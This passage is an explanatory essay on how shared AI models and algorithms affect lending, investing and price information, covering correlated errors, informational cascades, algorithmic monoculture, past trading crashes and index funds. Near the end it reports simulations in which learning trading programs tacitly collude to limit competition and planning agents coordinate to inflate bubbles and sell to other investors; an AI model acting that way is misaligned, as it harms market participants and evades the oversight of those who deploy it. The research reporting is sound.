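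Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that AI could strengthen local people as much as the centre. But they think coordination would still favour the centre where decisions depend heavily on one another, and they cite studies in which a single AI agent did better than a group of them. In a test described in Strange Loop Canon's *Why Coase needs Hayek*, however, having a frontier model manage other models cost four times as much as letting them compete for the work, and produced worse results. Neither finding is much evidence about lending, because tests like these mostly measure who is better at a task, and the loan officer's advantage is that she knows something the others don't.

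A more ambitious idea is that everyone will have an AI agent to bargain for them. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity, imagines the agent of a family whose child has asthma charging diesel trucks to enter their street. A delivery company's agent would work out whether to pay or take another route. At present the family's knowledge has no effect on the truck's route, because haggling with every delivery company would take far too long. Economists call such obstacles transaction costs, and *The Coasean Singularity?* predicts that AI agents will reduce them dramatically. Obadia (2026) sets out a programme on this idea at the British research agency ARIA, in which agents faithfully represent people.

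Such an agent could be very useful to the bracket maker. It might approach 200 lenders instead of three and answer each one's questions about the presses and the plant that is closing. A local fact would then reach many more lenders. But the agent works for the borrower, so lenders would have to wonder whether it was leaving out something that the loan officer's visit could have revealed.

An agent may also not know what its owner wants. Lynne Kiesling, writing in Knowledge Problem about a paper with Brennan McDavid and David Chassin, argues that agents move the knowledge problem into the relationship between a person and their agent. Her example is a household agent that buys electricity and charges the car overnight. People often discover their preferences only when they see a result and object to it. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) warns that if agents misunderstand what people want,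 prices may no longer reflect it.

### Can AI traders share what they know?

To bring local knowledge into a market, agents must also learn from one another's trades. Spyros Galanis, an economist at Durham University, tested whether AI traders can do this by giving three of them separate pieces of information and letting them bet on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a company's profits would exceed a certain level. Their combined information was always enough to determine the answer, so a market that used all of it would end with the correct outcome priced at 1.

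*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) reports results from 1,772 such markets in the first round of its experiment. In the two easier versions, the median market priced the correct outcome at almost 1. The median price fell to 0.73 in a harder version and to 0.5 in the hardest, no better than a coin toss.

In the hardest version, there were three facts, each equally likely to be true or false, and the bet paid out only if exactly two were true. Each trader saw two of the facts. All three were in fact true, so every trader saw two true facts and was unsure about the third. The first trader should therefore leave the price at 0.5. If she had seen two false facts, she would have known that the bet couldn't pay and pushed the price to zero, so the others can infer from a price of 0.5 that at least one of her facts is true. If the second trader takes this into account and also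 leaves the price at 0.5, the third can work out that all three facts are true. The AI traders usually failed to follow this reasoning.

Human subjects also struggle with such reasoning and mostly manage no more than two steps. Galanis also cites a study of 664 experimental markets in which prices reflected less than half of the private information that human traders held. When he repeated the experiment in April 2026 with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, results improved in the three easier versions but not in the hardest. There, the stronger models produced prices near 0.5 instead of prices that strongly favored the wrong outcome. This is some improvement, since an investor can at least tell that the price is uninformative. Newer models may do better.

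Each trader in these experiments starts with a private fact. In a real market, someone has to find that fact first, and three agents that read the same public filings would have much less to tell one another.

### Mistaken headquarters and identical ones

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model is about who owns things and how hard they work. It has no term for mistakes by headquarters. They assume that λ is never below 1, so in the model central direction at worst makes no difference.

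Suppose we drop that assumption, and coordination multiplies the value of a manager's effort by 1.5 when headquarters reads the market correctly but by only 0.5 when it misreads it. For the ten cafés with full capacity, where the threshold was 1.24, the average multiplier passes the threshold only if headquarters is right more than about 74% of the time. A good headquarters could be right that often. If it is right 90% of the time, the average multiplier is 1.4.

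Even so, the average doesn't show how the mistakes are distributed. When headquarters misjudges what people want to eat, the mistake affects all ten cafés. Ten managers deciding separately would make mistakes too, but some would probably get it right, and the others could see the queues outside those cafés and learn from them.

The model also has only one headquarters, so it can't represent the fifty banks that license the same AI. Their ownership is decentralised in the model's terms, but separate owners make separate judgments only if they have different information or think about it differently.

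Some evidence suggests that copies of a model crowd together. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents chose between two resources, A and B. Agents running on the model Haiku chose A every time in 48 versions of the test, even when told that nine agents were active. Agents running on another model, Luna, chose A 71% to 100% of the time, depending on the test's layout and whether they knew how many competitors they had. Rules helped only when they fixed every agent's choice.

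Prices can relieve this kind of crowding. Kiesling describes a simulation by Imas and Krishnan in which giving everybody an AI agent reduced welfare by 88% because of congestion, and introducing prices restored most of the gains. Interest rates are the prices in lending, so if fifty banks all want to lend to chipmakers, rates on those loans should fall until other borrowers look more attractive. But this helps the bracket maker only if some bank thinks it can repay. If all fifty rely on a model that wrongly predicts it will fail, they may refuse to lend to it at any rate.

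## Why does it matter whether investors judge independently?

When fifty banks judge the bracket maker separately, they make different mistakes, and some of these cancel out. If the banks all use the same model, they lose that advantage, but the model may be better than any single banker. Whether it should replace the bankers depends on how accurate it is and how independent their errors were. A simple statistical calculation can weigh these two factors against each other.

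### The error that averaging can't remove

Suppose 1,000 investors each estimate what a share in the chipmaker is worth. Each estimate is typically off by about $10, in either direction. The variance, which is the average squared error, is 100.

Averaging two investors' estimates cancels their errors if one is $10 too high and the other $10 too low, but not if both are $10 too high. The correlation between their errors, r, ranges from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

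Let s be the variance of each person's error and N the number of people. Squaring the sum of all N errors gives N terms in which an error multiplies itself, which average s, and N(N − 1) terms in which two people's errors multiply each other, which average r × s. Dividing the total by N² gives the variance of the crowd's average:

s × (r + (1 − r)/N)

The second part shrinks as the crowd grows, but the first part, r × s, stays the same. With s at 100 and r at 0.1, we can think of each investor's error as a shared part with a variance of 10 and a private part with a variance of 90. Averaging 1,000 people cuts the private part to 0.09, so the total is 10.09. With a million people, the total would still be about 10. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, apply the same formula to AI traders and call the remaining part a floor.

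The effective number of judges is how many fully independent judges would give an average as accurate as the correlated group's. Since n independent judges have a variance of s/n, it works out as

N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

In a large group this approaches 1/r, so the 1,000 investors are equivalent to about ten independent ones. The formula also applies to AI models. The nine in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had errors with an average correlation of 0.39, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent models.

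### How accurate one model has to be

A single model matches the crowd if its typical error is as small as the crowd's. For the 1,000 investors, the formula gives:

| Correlation between investors' errors | Effective number of judges | Crowd's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | $0.32 |
| 0.01 | 91 | $1.05 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | $3.18 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | $5.48 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | $7.07 |

At a correlation of 0.1, the model's typical error must be less than a third of an individual's $10. If the investors were fully independent, the model would have to be about 30 times as accurate as a person, which seems out of reach because share values are so uncertain. At 0.5, the variance to beat is about 50, so the model's error only needs to be about 30% smaller than an individual's. The case for dispersed judgment therefore depends on how independent people already are. Investors who read the same newspapers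 and learned to value companies from the same textbooks may not be very independent, however many of them there are.

The formula also covers investors who keep the final decision but all consult the same model. Suppose its advice cuts each person's typical error from $10 to $6 but raises the correlation between their errors from 0.1 to 0.5. The crowd's typical error then rises from $3.18 to about $4.24, even though each investor is more accurate. The advice would have to cut each person's error to about $4.50 to leave the crowd no worse off.

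A model can also supplement the crowd instead of replacing it. If the two are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, averaging their estimates halves the variance, from about 10 to about 5. In practice the gain would be smaller, because models learn from what people have written and so pick up some of their mistakes.

Investors who trade more have more influence on a share price, which helps if they are well informed. But if a few large funds do most of the trading, the price may reflect far fewer judgments than the number of investors suggests.

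### Copying, shared data and shared method

Correlation here means that investors tend to err in the same direction. Investors who all know that the chipmaker's factory has burned down will rightly agree that its shares are worth less. Agreement is a problem only when they are wrong together, which can happen in several ways.

Investors can fail to judge independently in three ways. The first is copying, as when a bank lends to a firm mainly because another bank did. The second is sharing data. Two banks that never communicate may both rely on a credit report that lists a debt the firm has already repaid. The third is sharing a method. Two banks with different information might both value firms at eight times last year's profit, and so both undervalue a firm that has just spent heavily on a new product.

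These three problems need different remedies. A bank can reduce copying by not telling its staff what other lenders decided, but this won't correct errors in the credit report. Better data won't help much if every bank applies the same bad formula to it. Reliance on one AI model can involve all three problems, because the model has learned from published opinions, the banks give it the same accounts, and it weighs those accounts the same way for every bank.

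### How sensible people end up copying

People may copy others for good reasons. Two 1992 papers, Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed that rational people can all ignore their own information. In an informational cascade, each person does best to follow the earlier choices, whatever that information suggests.

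Suppose investors decide one after another whether to back a start-up that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has done private research that gives the right answer 70% of the time. They can see what earlier investors did but not why, and they toss a coin if the evidence is evenly balanced.

1. The first investor's research is favourable, so she invests.
2. The second investor's research is also favourable, so he invests. Had it been unfavourable, it would have cancelled out hers, and he would have tossed a coin.
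3. The third investor's research is unfavourable. But she knows that the first investor's was favourable and that the second's probably was, which by itself makes the start-up about 75% likely to be good. Her own research lowers this to 57%, so she still invests.
4. The fourth investor learns nothing from the third, who would have invested either way. He therefore starts from the same 75% and also invests, whatever his research says. So does everyone after him.

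If the first two of 100 investors have favourable research and the other 98 have unfavourable research, all 100 still invest, although their combined evidence is overwhelmingly against the start-up. If two of the 98 had gone first, everyone would have refused.

When each person's research is right with probability p, the eventual cascade is right with probability p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²)). If p is 70%, the cascade is right about 75% of the time, so an investor far back in the queue does only slightly better than one who relies on their own research alone. If the 100 investors had voted without seeing one another's choices, the majority would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

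Banerjee points out that a person who ignores her own information to follow others is acting reasonably, but the people after her can no longer learn what she knew from her choice. He concludes that everyone might agree in advance to stop the first few people from seeing what others chose.

*Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey of the field by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), shows that a public announcement can make later decisions less accurate. Suppose an AI model publishes a rating of the start-up that is right 71% of the time, slightly more often than any investor's own research. The first investor should follow the rating even if her research disagrees, and so should everyone after her. Investors late in the queue are then right 71% of the time, compared with 75% without the rating. A rating that was right 90% of the time would help them, but they could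 have learned much more by pooling their research.

Cascades are less likely when prices can move, because an investor with bad news about a popular company can profit by selling its shares, which passes some of her information on to others. The survey therefore finds that cascades explain initial public offerings better than everyday share trading. When a company first sells shares to the public, US law requires it to charge everyone the same price. Orders tend to far exceed the number of shares on offer or fall far short of it, as we would expect if investors were following one another. Many loans and venture deals are also closer to a yes-or-no choice at a set price than to trading on an exchange.

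Cascades are also fragile. The people in a cascade know it rests on very little evidence, so a small piece of public news can reverse it. Agreement that comes from a shared AI model might last longer, because the model's users think the agreement rests on a lot of evidence.

### Forecasters who couldn't see one another

*Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (Da and Huang, 2019) tested how copying affects real forecasts. Da and Huang worked with Estimize, a website where professional analysts, students and other amateurs predict companies' quarterly earnings per share. Users could normally see everyone else's forecasts, and the average, before making their own.

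In data from 2012 to 2015, people who looked at others' forecasts before making their own were individually more accurate than people who didn't. But when Da and Huang averaged each group's forecasts separately, the average from people who hadn't looked was closer to the truth in 59% of 2,127 cases. This alone doesn't show that looking made the average less accurate, because people may have looked only when they knew little about the company.

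So in 2015 they ran an experiment in which the site hid the other Estimize forecasts for randomly chosen companies from randomly chosen users. These "blind" users could still see past earnings and Wall Street's average forecast. Da and Huang paired each blind forecast with one made within 24 hours by a user who saw the normal page, and kept the 103 earnings announcements with at least 15 pairs.

The users who could see the other forecasts were again more accurate individually, by about a quarter of a cent per share. But the average of the blind forecasts was more accurate in 62 of the 103 cases. A fair coin would come up heads at least that often about one time in forty, so the evidence is decent but not overwhelming.

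A comparison within the same group of people gave a similar result. In a pilot covering 13 companies, users could revise their forecasts after seeing everyone else's. The average of the original forecasts was more accurate than the average of the revised ones for ten companies, less accurate for two and equally accurate for one, even though the revisions made individual forecasts more accurate for most of the companies.

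To explain how individuals can improve while their average gets worse, Da and Huang use an identity: the squared error of the average equals the average squared error of the individuals minus their diversity, which is how far they spread around their own average. Suppose a company will earn 100 cents a share. Ann forecasts 90 and Ben forecasts 106, so their average is 98, only 2 cents off. If Ben sees Ann's forecast first and moves halfway towards it, he says 98. His own error falls from 6 cents to 2, but the average is now 94, which is 6 cents off. In squared terms:

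| | Average individual error | Diversity | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben can't see Ann's forecast | 68 | 64 | 4 |
| Ben can see it | 52 | 16 | 36 |

Ben has done nothing wrong, and anyone who scored only his forecasts would say he had improved. A company that tests an AI adviser by checking whether each user's forecasts get better would also miss the damage.

Estimize found the results convincing enough that it began hiding other people's forecasts from all users in November 2015. Across the same 1,641 companies, its average forecast was more accurate than Wall Street's 56.7% of the time before the experiments and 64.1% of the time after the switch. Other changes on the site may have contributed, but the improvement is consistent with the experimental results. The gain was smaller for companies with more than 30 forecasts.

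The experiment reduced only copying. Blind users could still see Wall Street's forecast, and presumably many of them read the same news and used similar methods, so the experiment can't show how much more accurate a fully independent crowd would have been.

### How a better algorithm can leave everyone worse off

A shared method can do harm even when nobody copies anyone else and the method is better than what it replaces. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* for two firms hiring one person each. The argument applies equally to two venture funds backing one start-up each from the same list.

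Each fund can rank the start-ups using its own analyst or an algorithm available to both. The two analysts are equally accurate and their errors are independent. The algorithm is more accurate but gives both funds the same ranking. The funds choose in random order, and each backs the start-up it ranks highest among those still available.

If both funds use the algorithm, the one that chooses second gets the algorithm's second choice. If both use analysts, the fund that chooses second often gets its own analyst's first choice, because the other analyst preferred a different start-up. So the algorithm improves the first pick but can make the second one worse. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee that has just hired the top person on its list and wants to hire another. It could take the runner-up, or meet again the next day and rank the remaining candidates again. Under Kleinberg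 and Raghavan's assumptions, ranking again gives a better second hire on average.

One can prove that, however accurate two funds' analysts are, there is some more accurate algorithm that each fund does best to use whatever the other does, even though both would do better if both used their analysts. The funds can't easily escape this by acting alone. When a fund using the algorithm chooses first, it makes better choices but leaves a poorer selection for its rival, and it has no reason to take that into account.

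The proof needs two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about the best start-up, each ranking's first choice must be better, on average, than its second. The fund that chooses second must also do better when the other fund's ranking is less accurate. Both conditions hold in some standard models of ranking errors but not all. In one common model, sharing a ranking makes no difference. In another, with 15 start-ups, a fund can do better by using its rival's ranking than by using an equally accurate independent one. If the algorithm is accurate enough, both funds gain from using it.

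The losses in the worked examples are small. In one they are about 4%, and in another, with three firms, each firm's average payoff falls from 0.552 to 0.551. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) later showed that when each firm picks its own source of advice, the total value is at least half of what the best mix of sources would achieve, for any number of firms and algorithms. Half is the worst case, so typical losses could be much smaller.

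That guarantee assumes that every source is more likely than not to put any two candidates in the right order. It weakens the more often a source fails to meet this condition, and in the extreme it disappears. The guarantee is therefore reassuring about a good model that makes random mistakes, but much less so about one that consistently underrates small manufacturers.

The result also depends on the first fund's choice being unavailable to the second. This is often true of private deals and loans, but two funds can both buy shares in the chipmaker, so the result fits that kind of investment less well.

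### When the best outcome matters more than the average

Averaging investors' judgments makes sense for estimating the value of a share, but it can be a poor way to choose start-ups. Suppose nine investors give a start-up 2 out of 10 and one gives it 10, while all ten give a rival 5. A fund that followed the averages would back the rival, by 5 to 2.8. If the investors decide separately, the first start-up can get funded by the one who gave it 10. She may well be wrong, but a venture fund can afford many failures if one success pays for them.

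Variety is valuable here even though no errors cancel out. Suppose ten funds each have $1 million to spend on developing a cheaper battery. Each design has a 5% chance of working, and the first one that works is worth $30 million in total, however many funds backed it. If all ten funds choose the same design, they spend $10 million for a 5% chance of success, which is worth $1.5 million on average. If they spend the same $10 million on ten unrelated designs, the chance that at least one works is about 40%, which is worth about $12 million on average. Backing different designs makes the spending profitable on average, even though no fund has become better at judging them.

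Ten funds that separately ask the same model for the best design are likely to get the same answer. The model could recommend ten different designs if someone asked for a varied list, but even that list would leave out any design it wrongly rates as hopeless. Banerjee's paper includes a similar result. If people can't see one another's choices, someone in a large enough group will almost certainly find the right option, but if they can, there is always some chance that nobody finds it, however large the group.

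Borrowers also benefit from variety, because the bracket maker needs only one of its three local banks to say yes. Suppose each bank wrongly refuses a sound firm 20% of the time and the banks' errors are independent. All three will refuse the firm 0.8% of the time. If they switch to a shared model that makes this mistake half as often, all three will refuse it 10% of the time. Sound firms are then more than twelve times as likely to go without a loan, even though each bank has become more accurate.

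But unsound firms also get three chances. If each bank wrongly accepts a bad borrower 20% of the time, at least one will do so 49% of the time, compared with 10% under the shared model. Which mistake matters more depends on the kind of investment. A venture fund can lose only what it puts in but may earn fifty times as much, so missing a great company costs it more than backing a bad one. A bank can lose the whole loan and earns only the interest, so the shared model may well be better for the banks, even if the town loses a good manufacturer.

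## Did algorithmic trading make investors act alike?

Financial firms have traded by computer since the 1980s, so there is a record of what happens when many investors follow similar rules. The best-known episodes are the crash of October 1987, the losses of quantitative funds in August 2007 and the flash crash of May 2010. The sellers had something different in common each time, although people often describe all three episodes as machines all selling at once. Only some of these similarities have much to do with judging companies.

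### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

Portfolio insurance was a formula for selling a pension fund's shares as prices fell, to limit its losses to a chosen amount. In one simple version, a fund with $100 million decides never to have less than $80 million, which leaves a cushion of $20 million. The fund puts three times the cushion, $60 million, into shares and keeps the rest in safe assets. If share prices fall 10%, the fund loses $6 million and its cushion shrinks to $14 million. Under the formula it can now hold only $42 million in shares, but it has $54 million, so it sells $12 million, or 22% of them.

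One fund can safely sell by formula as prices fall, as long as others are willing to buy. But in October 1987 such formulas governed $60–90 billion of shares, according to *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026), and a handful of institutions did much of the selling. The market fell about 10% in the three days to Friday 16 October. The presidential task force that investigated the crash estimated that the formulas then required at least $12 billion of sales, of which the funds had completed less than $4 billion. Some traders guessed that the rest was coming and sold first. On Monday the Dow Jones index of large US companies fell 22.6%.

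The insured funds all followed a selling rule that didn't depend on any judgment about individual companies. The economists Gerard Gennotte and Hayne Leland argued in 1990 that other investors made the fall worse by holding back from buying, because they couldn't tell the formulas' sales from sales by people with bad news and suspected that the sellers knew something. But share prices also crashed in countries with hardly any portfolio insurance, so the formulas can't be the whole explanation.

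### The quantitative funds in August 2007

The funds that lost money in August 2007 used statistical models to judge companies. A typical fund bought shares that its model rated cheap and bet against shares that it rated expensive, so that a rise or fall in the whole market would have little effect on its returns. The expected profits were small, so the funds borrowed to enlarge them. A fund with $100 million of its investors' money might hold $400 million of the cheap shares and bet against $400 million of the expensive ones. If the cheap shares fell 2% and the expensive ones rose 2%, the fund would lose $16 million, and its lenders might insist that it reduce its positions.

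Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo, then at MIT, couldn't see the funds' holdings, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same type, which bought shares that had just done badly and bet against those that had just done well. Without borrowing, the strategy lost nearly 7% from 7 to 9 August, then gained almost 6% on the 10th. They inferred that at least one large fund had sold its positions in a hurry, possibly to raise cash after losses on mortgage investments. The sales pushed prices against every fund with similar positions, and some of those funds then had to sell too.

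On this account, a need for cash started the losses and shared holdings spread them. Each fund had built its own model, but they held similar shares because they used similar methods and data. The quick rebound suggests that their opinions of the companies may have been sensible. A fund that had to sell on 9 August still lost money, because too many others had the same opinions and it couldn't wait for prices to recover.

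### The flash crash of May 2010

On 6 May 2010 the Dow fell by nearly 1,000 points, about 9%, and recovered most of the loss within about twenty minutes. In their official report, two US regulators traced the trigger to one investment company, which wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts tracking the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program set its selling rate at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

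High-frequency trading firms, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers. These firms keep their holdings small, so they soon began reselling the contracts, largely to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold even faster. A five-second trading halt in the futures market gave buyers time to return.

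As firms withdrew from trading individual shares, some prices became absurd. Shares in the consulting company Accenture briefly fell from about $40 to a cent. Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues later concluded that high-frequency traders didn't trigger the crash but made it worse by pulling out as conditions deteriorated.

Prices collapsed because one seller ignored the price and the usual buyers all left at about the same time. The high-frequency firms all kept a low limit on how much they would hold. They had no shared belief that Accenture was worth a cent, and none of them urgently needed cash.

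### Selling rules and shared opinions

Kohli's simulation tests whether the sellers' rules or their opinions cause the damage. It uses 33 years of real share returns to model AI agents that manage savings for many clients. At the current concentration of chatbot use, the agents' opinions are equivalent to those of about two independent investors, however many clients they serve. Market-wide selling still didn't increase when more clients shared a provider, because an agent that sells one share mostly moves the money into another.

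The market-wide selling came from automatic rules, which reduced a client's shareholdings when prices became volatile or losses passed a limit. In the worst 1% of five-day periods, the agents pushed the index down 1.47 to 1.90 times as far as a traditional robo-adviser did. The robo-adviser had the same views but reviewed each client only every 21 trading days. In a replay of the 2020 crash, agents holding 10% of the market deepened the fall by about 8.6 percentage points.

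This is only a simulation, and the result might change if a shared model told all its users to leave the stock market at the same time. But it suggests that crashes are a poor measure of the harm caused by shared judgment. If every agent underrates small manufacturers, money moves to other companies but the index barely changes, so there is no crash for regulators to investigate.

### Computers and people in the currency markets

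Researchers usually can't tell which trades a computer made. *Rise of the Machines* (Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues, 2013) uses data from a trading platform, used mainly by banks, that recorded whether a person at a keyboard or a computer had placed each order. Computers began trading there in 2003. By the end of 2007, they took part in nearly 60% of euro-dollar and dollar-yen trading and about 80% of euro-yen trading.

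Chaboud and colleagues gauged how similar the computers' strategies were by looking at how often computers traded with one another. Two computers that both want to buy euros at the same moment can't trade with each other, so similar strategies would make such trades rarer. If computers posted 40% of the prices and made 40% of the trades at posted prices, random matching would put computers on both sides of 16% of trades. In all three currency pairs, computers traded with each other less often than random matching would predict on more than 95% of days.

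The shortage of trades between computers could also arise if people were the ones acting alike, because it implies a shortage of trades between people too. Chaboud and colleagues think similar computer strategies are the more likely cause. Market participants told them that early trading programs used only a few strategies, and the pattern was strongest in euro-yen, where one of those strategies was especially common.

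That strategy was triangular arbitrage. A trader changes dollars into euros, euros into yen and yen back into dollars, and makes a profit if the three exchange rates are slightly inconsistent. Opportunities to make at least 0.01% existed about 0.5% of the time in 2003 and 2004, but only 0.03% of the time by 2007. Statistical tests indicate that algorithmic trading caused some of this decline, and that opportunities were rarer when the algorithms' strategies were more alike.

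In this case, acting alike did no harm because the computers were all correct. Arithmetic can show whether three exchange rates are consistent, so a second opinion adds nothing, but judging a company's prospects takes more than arithmetic. An earlier version of the paper, Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues (2009), found that people's trades accounted for much more of the lasting movement in the dollar's rates against the euro and the yen than computers' trades did, which suggests that people brought most of the new information to those markets. In the euro-yen market, people's and computers' trades appeared about equally informed.

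The earlier version also found no sign that computer trading made exchange rates more volatile. If anything, it slightly reduced volatility. But this finding is an average over two years, and single days can differ from it. On 16 August 2007 the yen rose sharply against the dollar at about 6 a.m. and again at noon, New York time. Both times computers as a group were selling dollars heavily, while the people who initiated trades were buying and selling in almost equal amounts. After noon people began to buy dollars, and part of the move reversed.

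Many of the sellers had borrowed yen cheaply to invest elsewhere and were rushing to repay. That strategy had collapsed before, including in October 1998, when the yen rose about 7% in a day and the platform had no computer trading. So the main problem was probably the shared strategy rather than the use of computers.

Shares, too, seem to move together more where computers trade more. *High Frequency Trading and Comovement in Financial Markets* (Malceniece, Malcenieks and Putniņš, 2019) studied twelve European markets that a new trading platform, Chi-X, entered at different times. It found that the resulting increase in high-frequency trading made share prices move more closely together. It attributed about a third of this effect to the faster spread of market-wide news, which is useful, and the rest to traders' similar strategies. The second part is bad for capital allocation, because investors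 learn less about a company from a share price that mostly follows other shares.

### Faster prices and less research

Trading programs can also discourage investors from looking for new information. Suppose an analyst could spend $120,000 to discover that the chipmaker's orders are slipping. Her fund owns 100,000 shares, and selling them before the price falls by $2 would save it $200,000, so the research is worth doing. But she has to sell gradually. If trading programs detect her selling and push the price down by $1 after the first 20,000 shares, the fund saves only $120,000. That just covers the cost of the research, so she may not do it next time.

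Weller (2018), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?*, tested for this effect using 54,879 observations, each covering one company's shares in one quarter. He compared share price movements before and at earnings announcements. The more research investors have done, the more of the movement comes before the announcement. An increase of one standard deviation in algorithmic trading, a fairly typical difference between observations, was associated with 9% to 13% less information in prices, up to a month before the announcement.

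A US experiment points the same way. From 2016 the securities regulator required traders to quote the shares of randomly chosen smaller companies in steps of five cents instead of one. Lee and Watts (2018) found in *Tick Size Tolls* that algorithmic trading in those shares fell by about 11%. Share prices before earnings announcements predicted the coming earnings better, people looked up more of the companies' official filings, and the shares moved less closely with the index. The wider step also changed other trading costs, so less algorithmic trading may not explain all of this. But the random selection makes the result more convincing than a simple correlation.

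All of this is consistent with the evidence that markets use public information quickly. Christensen, Timmermann and Veliyev (2024), in *Warp Speed Price Moves*, found that a company's share price almost always jumps after the company announces its earnings. They didn't measure how much of that speed comes from algorithms. Chaboud and colleagues review several studies of share trading that attribute faster price updates after news to computers. Computers can make prices reflect news faster once it is public and still give investors less reason to find it out beforehand.

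Research seems more valuable than speed for deciding which companies get money. The chipmaker's managers know their own earnings before anyone else, so they learn little from a price that reacts to the announcement within a second. They could learn more from outsiders who had studied their customers. But a month's warning about one quarter's profit would seldom change their decision about whether to build a factory. The loss would be more serious if trading programs also discouraged research into demand ten years ahead, and neither study measures whether they do.

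### Algorithms that learn to hold back

So far the computers have followed strategies that people designed. Reinforcement-learning programs instead try different actions and repeat the ones that made money. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated markets in which such programs traded on private information, and found that the programs learned to limit competition without communicating.

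In the paper's model, suppose two traders both know that an asset is worth $12 more than the market expects. If they compete, their buying raises the price by $8 on average. If they act as a cartel, they buy less, the price rises by only $6 on average, and each earns about 12% more than by competing. A trader who buys more while the other holds back earns even more, so each is tempted to cheat. But cheating pushes the price up further than usual, and the other trader can respond by competing hard in the next round.

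The programs arrive at this arrangement by trial and error. Each keeps a table of estimated payoffs for every action in every situation, where the situation includes how far the price last moved. Early on, while their opponents act at random, aggressive trading pays well. Once both programs trade aggressively, it pays less. By occasionally experimenting, they then learn that trading less aggressively pays better after a moderate price move. When both do this, the price again moves moderately, so the same situation recurs. After a large price move, both return to aggressive trading, which works as a punishment though nobody designed it as one.

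That works only if prices reveal what the other program did. In very noisy markets, the programs often hold back because of a learning error instead. Suppose one trades aggressively, other investors happen to push the price the same way, and it takes a large loss. Its table now gives aggressive trading a low score, so it rarely tries it again and the score stays too low. The error from a lucky gain doesn't last as long, because the program repeats the action and later results correct the estimate. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) reports that the programs earned cartel-like profits when noise was low or high, but not in between.

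This differs from herding, in which people set aside what they know. These programs all have the correct information, but each trades on only part of it. With $12 of good news, the price leaves out $4 under competition and $6 under a cartel. Making the programs' estimates more varied wouldn't directly address this gap, but adding informed competitors reduces it in the simulations.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling this collusion because the word normally means a secret agreement, and the programs made none. The objection to the word is fair, and Dou and colleagues concede that some economists wouldn't count the bad-luck version as collusion, but the price contains less information whatever the behavior is called.

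*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), a newer paper by the same group, describes programs that can plan ahead. They learn to buy together, push the price above the asset's fundamental value, and sell to investors who buy whatever has been rising. This is harder to sustain, because once a bubble is large each program gains by selling first. In the simulations, the programs still managed it when there were enough of these investors to exploit. Knowledge at Wharton covered the findings in October in *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026).

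Nobody has shown that this happens in real markets, and researchers can't see which traders use which algorithms. Goldstein thinks the results should carry over, because a program can't distinguish a laboratory from a real market. But the laboratory is much simpler than a stock exchange, and the programs in the 2025 paper needed between about 20 million and 50 billion rounds before their behavior stabilized. Firms could train theirs in simulated markets, as some already do, but programs trained separately might not have learned to cooperate with each other.

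### From trading to funding companies

Trading programs mostly shared narrow rules, such as when to sell or how to spot three exchange rates that were inconsistent with each other. Investors who use the same LLM could share something much broader, such as a way of interpreting company reports. Simonian (2026), in *The Algorithmic Market Hypothesis*, points out that people can read a traditional trend-following program's code to work out how it behaves, while an LLM's biases often stay hidden until they show up in its results. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, similarly argues that delegating to AI agents differs from algorithmic trading in more than sophistication, because people may be unable to understand how the agents decide.

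Mistakes in lending also take longer to reveal themselves than mistakes in trading. The quantitative funds' positions began to recover within days, and the 2010 crash reversed within minutes, partly because other investors could see that prices had moved too far. Anyone could tell that an Accenture share was worth more than a cent, and could profit at once by buying it. A lender that thinks other banks have misjudged the bracket maker has to lend $2 million and wait years to find out whether it was right.

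## Has index investing made prices less informative?

A mispriced stock gets corrected only if some investors judge what the company is worth, and a growing proportion of investors no longer do this. Suppose the nurse's pension provider puts her $400 a month into a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies. The fund divides the money in proportion to each company's market value. If the chipmaker makes up 7% of the index, the fund puts $28 into its shares without anyone there considering whether that is too much.

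About a decade ago, the investment strategist Inigo Fraser Jenkins called index investing worse than Marxism in a note whose title began "The Silent Road to Serfdom", after Hayek's book (Fortune, 2025). A planner at least tries to work out which industries need capital, and an index fund doesn't. But the fund copies proportions that come from the trades of active investors, who still pick companies. Index funds are therefore a large real-world test of how many people have to keep judging companies for prices to stay useful.

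### How much of the market is passive

In 1993 index funds held $23 billion of US shares, or 0.44% of the market, according to *Passive Investing and the Rise of Mega-Firms* (Jiang, Vayanos and Zheng, 2022). By the end of 2025 they held 19%, up from 11% ten years earlier, while actively managed funds' holdings had fallen from 18% to 11% of the market, according to the *2026 Investment Company Fact Book* from ICI, the fund industry's US trade association. Pension funds, hedge funds, individuals and others owned the rest. ICI describes index funds as still "relatively small investors".

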